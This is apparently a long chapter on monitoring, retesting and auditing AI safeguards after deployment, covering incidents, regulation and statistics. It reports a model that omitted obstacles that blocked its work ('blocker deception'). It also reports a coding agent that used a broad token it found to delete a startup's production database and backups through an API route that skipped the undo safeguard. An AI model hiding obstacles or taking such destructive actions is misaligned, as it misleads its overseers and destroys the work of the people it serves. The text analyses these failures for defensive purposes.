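| Stray characters and errors in replies | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Rolled back on September 2 |
| Software sometimes discarded the likeliest next token | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rolled back on September 4 for Haiku and September 12 for Opus 3 |

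The first bug initially sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made this far more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

A fault that affects a small share of requests can affect a large share of users, which matters when a team grades its severity. At a constant error rate of 0.8% per message, someone who sends 45 messages has a 1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 30% chance of at least one error, if the errors are independent. They weren't independent here, because once a conversation had reached the wrong server, later messages tended to go there too. As a result, some people had a bad session while others noticed nothing.

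The second bug occasionally made very unlikely tokens likely. Answers to English questions might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code might contain obvious errors.

An earlier repair exposed the third fault. To choose the next token, the software compares the candidates' probabilities, a calculation that Anthropic divides among many chips. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so different steps could rank different tokens highest, and the most likely token was sometimes dropped. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. Anthropic replaced that method with an exact one that was slightly less efficient.

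Anthropic's tests before release included benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trials on small groups of users. They missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still finish a task correctly. User complaints revealed the problem, but when they began in early August they looked like normal variation in feedback. Anthropic opened its investigation only late in the month, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

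The bugs were hard to diagnose because they produced different symptoms on different platforms, and because Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected them to that day's traffic change. Anthropic corrected the first bug after 30 days, and the correction took another 12 days to reach the company's own platforms and Google Cloud. The rollout to Amazon's Bedrock service was still under way when Anthropic published its account.

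Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) records that on September 12 the company told users it had found the causes and deployed a fix for each. The company kept the incident open for five more days to watch for further problems, then closed it. It also developed more sensitive evaluations, added a test for unexpected characters, and promised to run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve users. Continuous checks on those systems might have caught the routing bug, which a test on a correctly configured server would always miss.

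### Instructions as a quick repair

Adding a line to the system prompt is one of the quickest remedies, but Anthropic found in 2026 that it can make a model perform worse in other ways. Its Opus 4.7 model tended to write too much, so on April 16 the company told models in Claude Code to use at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 in a final answer. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* reports that several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. After complaints, engineers ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt one at a time. One test showed that the new line lowered performance by 3% on both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

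Two other changes had already made Claude Code worse that spring. On March 4, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to shorten long waits, and it reversed this on April 7 after users objected. On March 26, it introduced a change meant to clear old reasoning once from a session that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, so Claude kept losing the record of why it had done things. Human and automated code review missed the bug, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, which it fixed on April 10.

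As in 2025, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's own use initially reproduced the problems. The new faults were in Claude Code and related products, not in the systems that run the models, so they don't prove that the earlier corrections failed, but they suggest that those corrections were too narrow. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to introduce changes gradually if they might make the model less capable.

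Anthropic thinks the reasoning bug made users reach their usage limits sooner, so this time it also reset those limits for all subscribers, on April 23. The reset gave users back some of the usage they had lost, but not the time they had spent on bad code.

In November 2026, OpenAI added instructions to Codex to correct a fault in its new GPT-6.2 Astra model. In two tests, Astra failed more often than its predecessor to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". The instructions substantially reduce these omissions, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This remedy is quick and avoids retraining, but it leaves the tendency in the model. A company that runs Astra in its own software would need to write and test similar instructions itself.

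### A database deleted in nine seconds

An agent can make a harmful mistake too quickly for anyone to contain it. On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a programming agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* relays founder Jeremy Crane's account that one command deleted both the database and its backups, causing a 30-hour outage.

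Railway, which hosted the database, published its own report of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by an employee, Abdelwahab. The agent had been trying to fix something unrelated and decided that deletion would help. It found a token (a code that lets software act on an account) on the user's computer, and this token gave access to everything in the account. Railway offered tokens with narrower access, but Abdelwahab admits that the company had not made the choice clear.

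Railway also had a safeguard against this mistake. Customers who deleted a database through its website had 48 hours to undo it. The agent instead used Railway's programming interface, which deleted data immediately. As with the photo-printing company's agent, the safeguard didn't cover the route the agent took.

The backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, according to Crane's account in TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, and PocketOS began rebuilding what it could by hand. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, lists significant data loss. But Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, and Abdelwahab reports that it recovered the database with all of the customer's data. The deletion, which had looked permanent,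 was therefore reversed, except for the outage and the work it caused.

Railway then changed its process so that deletions through the programming interface take effect after 48 hours, as its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) confirms. The company also delays the deletion of backups. These delays help only if someone notices the deletion in time, so Abdelwahab's conclusion that the problem can't happen again is too strong. PocketOS would have noticed within minutes, but another customer might not open an archive for months. The narrower tokens are still worth having, because an agent with a broad token could also do other kinds of damage.

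Other organisations may have no second copy. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an October 2026 case in which an agent reportedly deleted a finished season of a Swedish competition show. The backup system had failed, so the producers had to edit the season again from the raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. Both explanations could be true, since a person must have given the agent access to the server. To correct the fault, it would be more useful to know why the agent had permission to delete the files and why nobody had noticed that the backup didn't work.

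### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act legally requires providers of high-risk systems to follow parts of this procedure. A provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells or uses it under its own name. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices.

Article 72 requires providers to have a plan for monitoring each system after its release, and to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately make it comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, and must inform the organisations that distribute and use it. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

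Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or probably did. The latest date depends on the harm:

- two days after learning of a widespread breach or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure,
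- ten days after learning of a death,
- 15 days after learning of any other serious incident.

The provider can send an incomplete report first and add the details later. It must then investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. This makes preserving evidence a legal duty, which a provider could breach by rushing to retrain a faulty model.

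These duties do not yet bind providers of high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring. The rules will apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

Even after those dates, Article 73 would probably not apply to faults like those at OpenAI, Anthropic and PocketOS, because a general chatbot or programming agent is not usually a high-risk system. Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to record serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and to report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

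## Testing safeguards again after the system changes

After an update, a repair or a few months of use, a safeguard may no longer behave as it did when it was tested, so its owner has to decide whether to test it again. Auditors face the same decision with ordinary software, and the PCAOB has a rule for it called benchmarking.

### When an old test is still good enough

Benchmarking applies to fully automated controls, such as a rule in payment software that blocks a second payment of the same invoice. Unlike a person, who may get tired or skip steps, a program that worked last year should work the same way this year if nobody has changed it. The PCAOB therefore lets an auditor rely on the last test, called the baseline, instead of repeating it. The auditor must verify that the control hasn't changed since then. The company also needs effective general controls over program changes, access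 to programs and computer operations, and the auditor must keep testing those. Without these controls, an employee could switch the rule off in March and back on before the auditor checks it in December.

An unchanged program can still give wrong results if something it depends on has changed. PCAOB's example is a program that calculates interest from a table of rates. The auditor also considers how closely the control matches a defined program, how often the software changes, and whether a reliable record shows when programmers last compiled the program (turned the source code into the version that runs).

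The table applies these conditions to three safeguards.

| Condition | Refund cap in a shop's own code | Guard model on the company's own servers | Guard model that a supplier hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without human judgement | Yes | Yes, if it blocks automatically | Yes, if it blocks automatically |
| Matches a defined program | Yes | Yes, a known set of files | Only a name and perhaps a version number |
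| Company controls who can change it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company can show that it hasn't changed | Yes | Yes, if it records every file and setting | Rarely |
| Changes rarely | Usually | The company decides | The supplier decides |
| Still suits the inputs it receives | Usually | Uncertain | Uncertain |

The guard model on the company's own servers meets most of the conditions. The company can calculate a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, for the guard's weights, software, policy and threshold. If these match the baseline hashes, nobody has changed the guard.

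The PCAOB tells auditors to set a new baseline for a control after a time. In deciding when, they consider whether the control is sensitive to business conditions that may have changed. For example, a control designed for a file that contains only positive amounts stops working once staff start posting credits, which are negative. Such changes are occasional in accounting, but people phrase requests to a chatbot in new ways every day, so a baseline for its safeguards is less reliable.

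The PCAOB also considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software when the vendor doesn't let customers change the code. A hosted model is different because the supplier can change it at any time, perhaps without telling anyone.

The rule is still useful for the ordinary software around a model. An auditor could benchmark the refund cap, or the code that sends every message through the guard, and use the time saved to test the guard itself.

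### How a deployed system changes

Many language models don't learn from their conversations, and their weights stay fixed between releases. But the rest of the system can change in the meantime, and so can the people who use it.

Some examples in the table come from *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a European research centre on regulation. The paper is part of a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to.

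| Change | Do the weights change? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learning during use | Yes, continually | A fraud detector adjusts itself after each confirmed case |
| Periodic retraining | Yes, at each release | A retailer retrains its hiring tool on the last twelve months of applications |
| Supplier's update | Often | A vendor replaces the language model inside the hiring tool |
| Edited prompt or retrieved data | No | A pharmacy adds new medicine leaflets |
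| Stored memory | No | An assistant keeps a note that a user claimed to be a nurse |
| New users | No | The retailer extends the tool from shop staff to all its jobs |
| Opponents who adapt | No | Someone publishes a new way around the filter |

A company that retests only when the model's version number changes will miss the last four. Stored memory is particularly hard to test because it differs between users. A tester with a new account won't reproduce the behaviour of an assistant that has six months of notes about someone, so some test accounts need realistic memories.

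New inputs can cause errors even when the system itself hasn't changed. In one of COSO's examples, a procurement team used AI to extract discount terms from suppliers' contracts. One supplier adopted a new template with unfamiliar wording, and the tool classified it as "no discount". The team then had the software flag new types of template, and checked the tool's accuracy across all active suppliers every quarter.

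A safeguard can also fail because another system that supplies its inputs has changed. CERRE imagines a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second system monitors patients afterwards and uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds, with looser ones for low-risk patients. The supplier of the first system recalibrates it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The risk estimates now mean something slightly different from those used in the second system's original tests, so the second system may perform worse even though its own software is the same.

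### A retest procedure

Suppose a supplier replaces the model behind the online pharmacy's assistant. The pharmacy's output filter hasn't changed, but nobody has tested it on the new model's replies.

The pharmacy needs a list of events that trigger a retest. COSO recommends reassessing risk before a significant change takes effect, including changes to models, training data, prompts, retrieval connections, safety filters and links to other software. New users and new attacks can appear without a planned change, so the list also needs drift alarms, newly published attacks and a deadline for the next full test. The size of the retest can depend on the change. A fixed set of automated tests can run after every prompt edit, while a week of testing by skilled attackers makes more sense for a new model.

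That fixed set, called a regression set, contains harmful and harmless cases with agreed verdicts, including every past failure. The pharmacy runs the old and new versions on the same cases and compares the results case by case, because similar totals can hide new faults. Suppose the old version catches 360 of 400 harmful cases and the new one catches 345. The new version misses 30 that the old one caught, and catches 15 that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, each of these 45 differences would be equally likely to favor either version, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The pharmacy should read the 30 new misses regardless of the statistical result, since they might all concern the same medicine.

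A fixed set of test attacks becomes less informative as developers adjust the filter to pass it. The pharmacy therefore also needs new attacks by people who know how the new version works and can change tactics when it blocks them. COSO recommends simulated adversarial exercises as one way to find problems that routine monitoring misses. Developers can add any successful attack to the regression set after they fix the problem.

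Next, the pharmacy can run the new filter in shadow mode while the old one continues to protect customers. Staff read the conversations on which the two filters disagree. If there are 20 a day and each takes three minutes to read, a week's worth takes about seven hours. These conversations won't include harm that both filters miss, so staff should also read a random sample of the rest. Shadow mode is less useful for testing a new main model, because a customer's second message depends on the reply to the first.

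The pharmacy then sends a small share of the traffic to the new version and increases that share in stages, rolling back if the new version crosses limits agreed in advance. Rollback is possible only if the supplier still offers the old model, so the pharmacy should first check that it does.

Finally, someone other than the developer approves the release. The record, which becomes the next baseline, should list the versions tested, the results and any failures the pharmacy decided to accept.

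### How many clean tests are enough

A fixed rule, such as a refund cap, may need to pass only one test. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer once and a harmful one later. If a prompt gets a harmful answer 2% of the time, a single test will miss the problem 98% of the time. An attacker who sends that prompt 100 times has about an 87% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

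More tests give a limit on how often the safeguard is likely to fail. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests find no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation is poor for a handful of tests but very good for hundreds.

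| Independent tests | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 100% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% |

If a safeguard passes 3,000 tests without a failure, this suggests that its failure rate is below 0.1%, but only for cases like those tested. If all 3,000 were typed questions in English, they provide little evidence about photographs or questions in Polish. The failure rate is also an average, whereas an attacker looks for the worst case. A filter could fail on only one request in 100,000 and still be useless against someone who has found that request and can repeat it.

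The tests also have to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 cases consist of 300 attacks, each in ten slightly different wordings. If results within each group of ten have a correlation of 0.5, a standard correction from survey sampling gives:

effective tests = 3,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 545

The upper bound then rises from 0.1% to about 0.55%. Adding more wordings of the same 300 attacks would barely reduce it.

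The same arithmetic limits how well a staged release can rule out rare failures. If the pharmacy gives the new version 1% of its 5,000 daily conversations, staff could check all 350 in a week and find no failures, but the upper bound on the failure rate would still be about 0.9%. The pharmacy would need 600 days of such results at this stage to support a rate below 0.01%, compared with six days at full traffic. A small first stage can still catch a serious fault before it affects many customers.

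### Retraining on a system's own decisions

Random variation can also trigger an unnecessary retest or repair. COSO's expense-monitoring company retrains its model when monthly precision or recall falls below a limit, so it would have this problem if it received few improper claims. Suppose it receives 40 improper claims a month, the model's true recall is 90%, and the limit is 85%. Measured recall would fall below the limit by chance in about one month in ten. Each false alarm would lead to retraining, which can introduce new errors, so it helps that the company compares the old and new versions side by side before approving the new one.

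In another of COSO's examples, a company retrains or rolls back a sales-forecasting model only after its errors exceed the limit for two periods in a row. Applying the same rule to the expense monitor would reduce its false alarms to about one month in 100, if they occur independently from month to month, but the company would respond a month later to a real decline.

The company also has to find improper claims that the model missed in order to calculate recall. Suppose reviewers read only the claims that the model flags, and the model misses fake taxi receipts. The receipts then enter the next set of training data as honest claims, and the retrained model may become more likely to accept them. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs affect its later inputs. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged claims each month would help to break the loop and would provide an estimate of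 recall.

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Providers must also address any of these feedback loops that remain. Finding bias may require data on people's ethnicity or health, which privacy law protects. An amendment to the Act lets companies use such data in exceptional cases, under strict conditions, and specifically mentions outputs that influence future inputs.

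### Changes that a supplier doesn't announce

A company that uses a supplier's model through an API may not know when to retest its safeguards. The supplier might replace the model, compress it or change the hardware it runs on without telling its customers.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a cheap way to detect such changes. Their software sends the letter "x" and asks for a single token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. A log probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives a token. These numbers vary slightly even if the model hasn't changed, partly because the servers process each request alongside others. The software therefore repeats the request and compares the averages from two periods:

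*S* = (1/*m*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

Here *m* is the number of tokens, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the earlier and later periods. To judge whether *S* is unusually large, the software mixes the two samples, splits them at random many times, and counts how often the random groups differ by at least as much.

In tests on 290 altered versions of five small open models, this method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 92% of the time. Comparing answers to algebra questions did so 88% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The method is more clearly cheaper, since hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for the algebra questions.

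The same team monitored 189 endpoints, each a model from a particular supplier, and found 37 suspected changes, an average of 0.86 per endpoint per year. If that rate were constant, a company that retested once a year would have a 58% chance of at least one change between tests. But the rate varied from zero on OpenAI's 19 endpoints to 2.2 a year on Fireworks endpoints.

Nobody confirmed these changes. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the suppliers, but Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't respond. PCAOB tells auditors to ask about changes at a supplier if the supplier's last audit report is too old. Because informal questions may not get an answer, a company should probably put a right to be told about changes in its contract, as COSO also suggests.

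In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) developed a way to detect changes to a model from its text output alone, because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned log probabilities. The method uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token of the reply. With the model's randomness at its lowest setting, most prompts produce the same first token every time, but a border input sometimes produces one of the two tokens and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie.

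The software finds border inputs by sending many short prompts three times each and keeping those that receive more than one answer. It later sends the same prompts again to see whether the mix of answers has changed. Three replies to one prompt aren't enough to establish a change, because even an unchanged model choosing between two equally likely tokens would give the same one three times with a probability of 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%. The team usually averaged over five prompts and counted a change only if the new pattern lasted at least four days.

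Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints appeared to change. Together AI's public list of changes confirmed one of these. The company had begun sending requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. Monitoring would have alerted customers who hadn't read the list.

Both methods check only the start of a model's reply, so they could miss a change that just makes answers shorter. *You've Changed* (2025) instead compares linguistic features of longer passages to look for changes. This takes far more text than a one-token check, and the paper's experiments included 2,000 fictional reviews from each OpenAI model.

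The company should run its regression set after an alert, because detecting a change doesn't show whether the system has become less safe. The absence of an alert is also only weak evidence that the system is still as safe as before. If a supplier makes a separate misuse classifier more lenient, the model will still respond to the prompt "x" in the same way, so there will be no alert. The company should therefore also regularly run some cases that the classifier should block and some similar but harmless ones.

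### Who should run the tests

Developers who retest their own safeguard may repeat the assumptions that caused its faults. An outside tester who relies on the same AI model as the developers can repeat them too. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three scales and uses the lowest grade as the overall result.

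One scale concerns who controls the tester. The developers may test their own work, or the tester may be another team under the same management, an outside firm that the company pays, or, at the far end of the scale, someone whom neither the developers nor the company appoints or pays. Another scale covers shared technical components, such as the model, its training data and its guardrails. The last concerns who could have altered the evidence. An agent's own account of its actions gets the lowest grade, followed by logs that the supplier controls. Records that would reveal later tampering get a higher grade, and records from protected hardware, which also guards against fabrication, get the highest.

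A tester that shares components with the system tends to miss the same faults, just as similar layers of safeguards do. If tester and system each miss a share *p*, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then:

share that both miss = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If two testers each miss 10% of faults, and their misses are independent, 1% of faults will get past both. A correlation of 0.5 between their misses raises this to 5.5%. Adding more testers of the same kind helps little, because at that correlation any number of them is equivalent to at most two independent ones.

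Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit of an agent would find only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. The figure illustrates how badly such an audit could perform, but it comes from a model with assumed inputs, not from measurement. One assumption is that two agents from the same family share the cause of 90% of their misses.

Their warning about incomplete evidence has better support. They report on a provider of verification software that checked public web addresses for changes. Of the 298 pages whose content changed, 294 stayed the same length, so a check that compared only lengths would have missed those changes. A company that verifies a guard by the size of its files could miss changes in the same way, so it should compare hashes.

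Using the lowest grade is strict. If a regulator appointed an excellent tester who had to rely on the supplier's logs, the audit would receive a 1. The lowest grade shows which part most needs improvement, but it makes very different audits look equally weak. The pharmacy could improve on several scales without hiring anyone by having staff from outside the project write the fresh attacks, using another developer's model to grade the replies, and having a pharmacist check a sample of the grades.

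### Approving changes in advance

Some regulators let a developer obtain approval for future changes before making them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan when the manufacturer applies to sell the device. If it approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024), a law firm's commentary on an earlier version of the guidance, suggests that these plans may be particularly useful for AI devices designed to evolve.

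Under the EU AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. Article 43(4) requires the provider to repeat this "conformity assessment" after a substantial modification. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage in the Act, adds that the original assessment must have covered these changes. This summer's Digital Omnibus left Article 43(4) unchanged.

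| | FDA plan | AI Act, Article 43(4) |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer describes | Changes, methods for testing and introducing them, and their effects | Changes to the system and its performance |
| Who reviews it beforehand | The FDA | Often only the provider, but an outside body for some systems |
| Change within the plan | No new application | No new conformity assessment |
| Change outside the plan | May need a new application | New assessment if the change is substantial |

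The most important difference is who reviews the plan. For most high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring, the provider does its own assessment. The provider of a hiring system could therefore approve its own future changes, whereas a US device manufacturer has to convince the FDA. The EU's approach is quicker but gives less protection against a provider that underestimates the risk.

The learning exception doesn't obviously apply to a language model whose weights stay fixed between releases. Its provider would probably rely on the Act's broader definition of a substantial modification, which covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment. To count, a change must also affect compliance with the Act's requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to write the original assessment.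 A broad one could cover many later updates but would require more testing at the start.

For several common changes, it is still hard to tell whether they count as substantial modifications. CERRE asks whether a retailer substantially modifies a hiring tool by retraining it on recent applications or lowering the score needed to reach the shortlist. A customer, such as this retailer, that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its legal provider and take on the provider's duties. CERRE suggests that regulators publish examples of changes that do and don't count, as they already do for medical software. CERRE also lists new filters and changed safety thresholds among the changes that could affect compliance, so repairing a safeguard might itself require a new assessment.

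Retesting can itself raise legal questions. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE says it is unclear how this applies when a company shows a new version to selected users to compare it with the old one. Article 60 provides a regulated route for real-world tests of high-risk systems, so before starting a staged release, a provider should check whether it needs to use that route.

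Advance approval also covers only the changes a provider has planned. In CERRE's hospital example, the supplier could update the risk-scoring system under an approved plan without a new conformity assessment. The hospital would still need to retest the alarm system that uses those scores.

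## Whether the audit distinction fits systems that change

Auditors mostly apply the preventive and detective classes to processes that change little from year to year. AI systems change so often that a test quickly loses its value. The classes may no longer fit such systems, or organisations may only need to apply the classes differently.

COSO takes the second view. Its *Internal Control–Integrated Framework*, last revised in 2013, is the standard framework for internal control. In its February 2026 guidance on generative AI, COSO calls the framework "a durable foundation" for governing the technology. It tells organisations to design preventive, detective and corrective controls for each significant risk and to decide how to measure whether those controls work. Lamb (2026), in *COSO Issues GenAI Guidance*, notes that COSO applied its existing framework instead of proposing a new governance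 structure.

COSO had earlier applied the framework to software bots that follow fixed rules. It says generative AI differs because its outputs vary, its models and prompts change frequently, and automation can turn a small error into a large one. It therefore advises organisations to treat each output as a claim that needs checking and to move towards continuous risk assessment and monitoring, neither of which requires a new class of control.

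COSO has an interest in this conclusion because the framework is its own. It also supports its advice with short examples rather than a comparison of organisations that did and didn't follow it. Still, it is hard to dispute its basic argument that someone has to stop unwanted events, find the ones that get through and repair the damage, whatever the technology. It is less clear whether sorting controls this way helps an organisation manage a system whose parts keep changing one another.

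### Tolerance ranges

COSO suggests that the definition of a "control failure" may need to change. Since a single miss doesn't show that a classifier is broken, COSO expects organisations to rely less on pass or fail and more on acceptable ranges for several measures at once, such as accuracy, data leakage, bias and how quickly the model changes. A control would then fail when its measures fell outside those ranges.

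COSO gives no numbers, but *AEGIS* includes a worked example. The paper describes a system for governing medical AI that changes after release, and the example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system tests each new version on the same records from 4,067 patients. It rejects any version with a sensitivity (the medical term for recall) below 0.65. The thresholds for clinical review are a sensitivity of 0.66 and a specificity of 0.60. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that the model leaves unflagged. A separate drift score triggers an alarm at 0.90.

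The gap between review and rejection is narrow. If 300 of the patients had sepsis, one percentage point of sensitivity would be three patients. An organisation that sets such limits should check that its test set is large enough to distinguish a result that requires review from one that requires rejection.

Using more measures also causes more false alarms. If each of six independent measures has a 5% chance of leaving its range in a given month when the system is healthy, there is a 1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26% chance that at least one will.

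A tolerance range also shouldn't be used to justify ignoring individual events. A bank whose filter stays within its range would still need to help any customer whose balance leaked. Understood this way, COSO's proposal is a more detailed version of reasonable assurance.

### When prevention hides the evidence

A successful preventive control removes some of the evidence that people need to judge it. Suppose staff find ten harmful replies a day that got past an output filter. The number depends on both the filter's recall and the number of harmful replies the model wrote:

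harmful replies delivered = harmful replies written × (1 − recall)

If ten harmful replies are delivered, the model could have written 200 and the filter could have a recall of 95%, or the model could have written 100 and the filter could have a recall of 90%. If the number later rises to 20, attacks may have doubled or the filter may have become worse. The operator should investigate accounts if attacks have doubled and repair the filter if it has become worse, but can't tell which has happened from the delivered replies alone.

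The remedy is to label a random sample of what the filter blocked. Suppose it blocks 690 replies a day, and reviewers judge 55 of a sample of 200 (27.5%) to be harmful. Then about 190 of the 690 were probably harmful. Counting the 10 harmful replies the filter missed, the estimated recall is 190 / (190 + 10) = 95%. Sampling error gives a 95% confidence interval of about 94% to 96%, which rules out a recall of 90%.

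This calculation assumes that staff found every harmful reply that was delivered. If they found only half, the true number is 20 and recall is about 90% after all. The operator therefore also needs a random sample of delivered replies, which has to be much larger because harm is rare among them.

Input guardrails are harder to check this way because a blocked prompt has no reply to label. The operator can run a sample of blocked prompts through the model in isolation, with its tools disconnected, and label the replies without delivering them. This shows one reply the model could have given, but not how the conversation would have continued. Blocking also affects the number of attempts. One person may reword a blocked request 20 times while another gives up, so it helps to count accounts as well as attempts.

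### Warnings that change the outcome

Hospitals face a harder version of this problem. If a model warns that a patient is about to decline and doctors prevent the decline, the warning looks like a false alarm in the patient's record. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe such a model as a victim of its own success.

Suppose a model monitors 1,000 patients and raises alerts for 100 of them. Without extra treatment, 50 of those 100 would deteriorate, as would 20 of the other 900. Doctors act on the alerts and save 30 patients.

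| | If nobody acted on the alerts | After doctors acted |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with alerts who deteriorate | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Apparent precision | 50% | 20% |
| Apparent recall | 71% | 50% |

The model is equally good in both columns. A hospital that looked only at the second might retrain it or switch it off.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 0.16, measured sensitivity was off by about 40% and measured precision by about 65%, although the model itself had not changed. They propose a correction:

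true precision = observed precision − (effect of the model ÷ share of patients with alerts)

The model's effect is the change it causes in the share of all patients who deteriorate. In the example, this is −30/1,000 = −0.03, so true precision is 0.20 + 0.03/0.10 = 0.50. The −0.03 is hard to estimate because nobody observes what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment. Ansari and colleagues estimate it from the effect of the treatment, but this works only under the untestable assumption that they have measured everything that influenced both who was treated and who deteriorated.

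A hospital could instead hide the alerts for a random group of patients and judge the model on them. This gives an unbiased result, but may deny those patients useful care. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) considers judging a model only on patients who received standard care. Doctors don't choose whom to treat at random, though, so these patients may differ from the others. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) adds that a hospital must first define, in causal terms, what it wants to detect, because that definition limits which data it can use.

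Retraining on the altered records can make the model worse. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this using data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. In one simulation, a model predicted deaths in intensive care, and 5% of its correct warnings prevented a death. After one round of retraining, the model raised 73 false alarms per 100 survivors (a specificity of 0.27), compared with 56 (0.44) if the warnings had no effect. Leaving the affected patients out of the training data, or recording which patients they were, didn't fully restore the model's performance. The simulation also assumed that some patients died because doctors trusted a reassuring prediction, which may explain part of the decline.

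Scotland's health service has had to plan for this problem. It calculates a risk score for emergency hospital admission for almost the whole population, and family doctors can use the score to offer early care. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (2024), Liley, Bohner and colleagues trained version 4 of the score on records from years when doctors could already act on version 3. If version 3 had led doctors to help a certain kind of patient, those patients would look safer in the records than they were. Version 4 might then give them low scores, and they could lose the care that had kept them well. Liley and colleagues propose showing doctors the higher of the two scores, which would be slightly less accurate.

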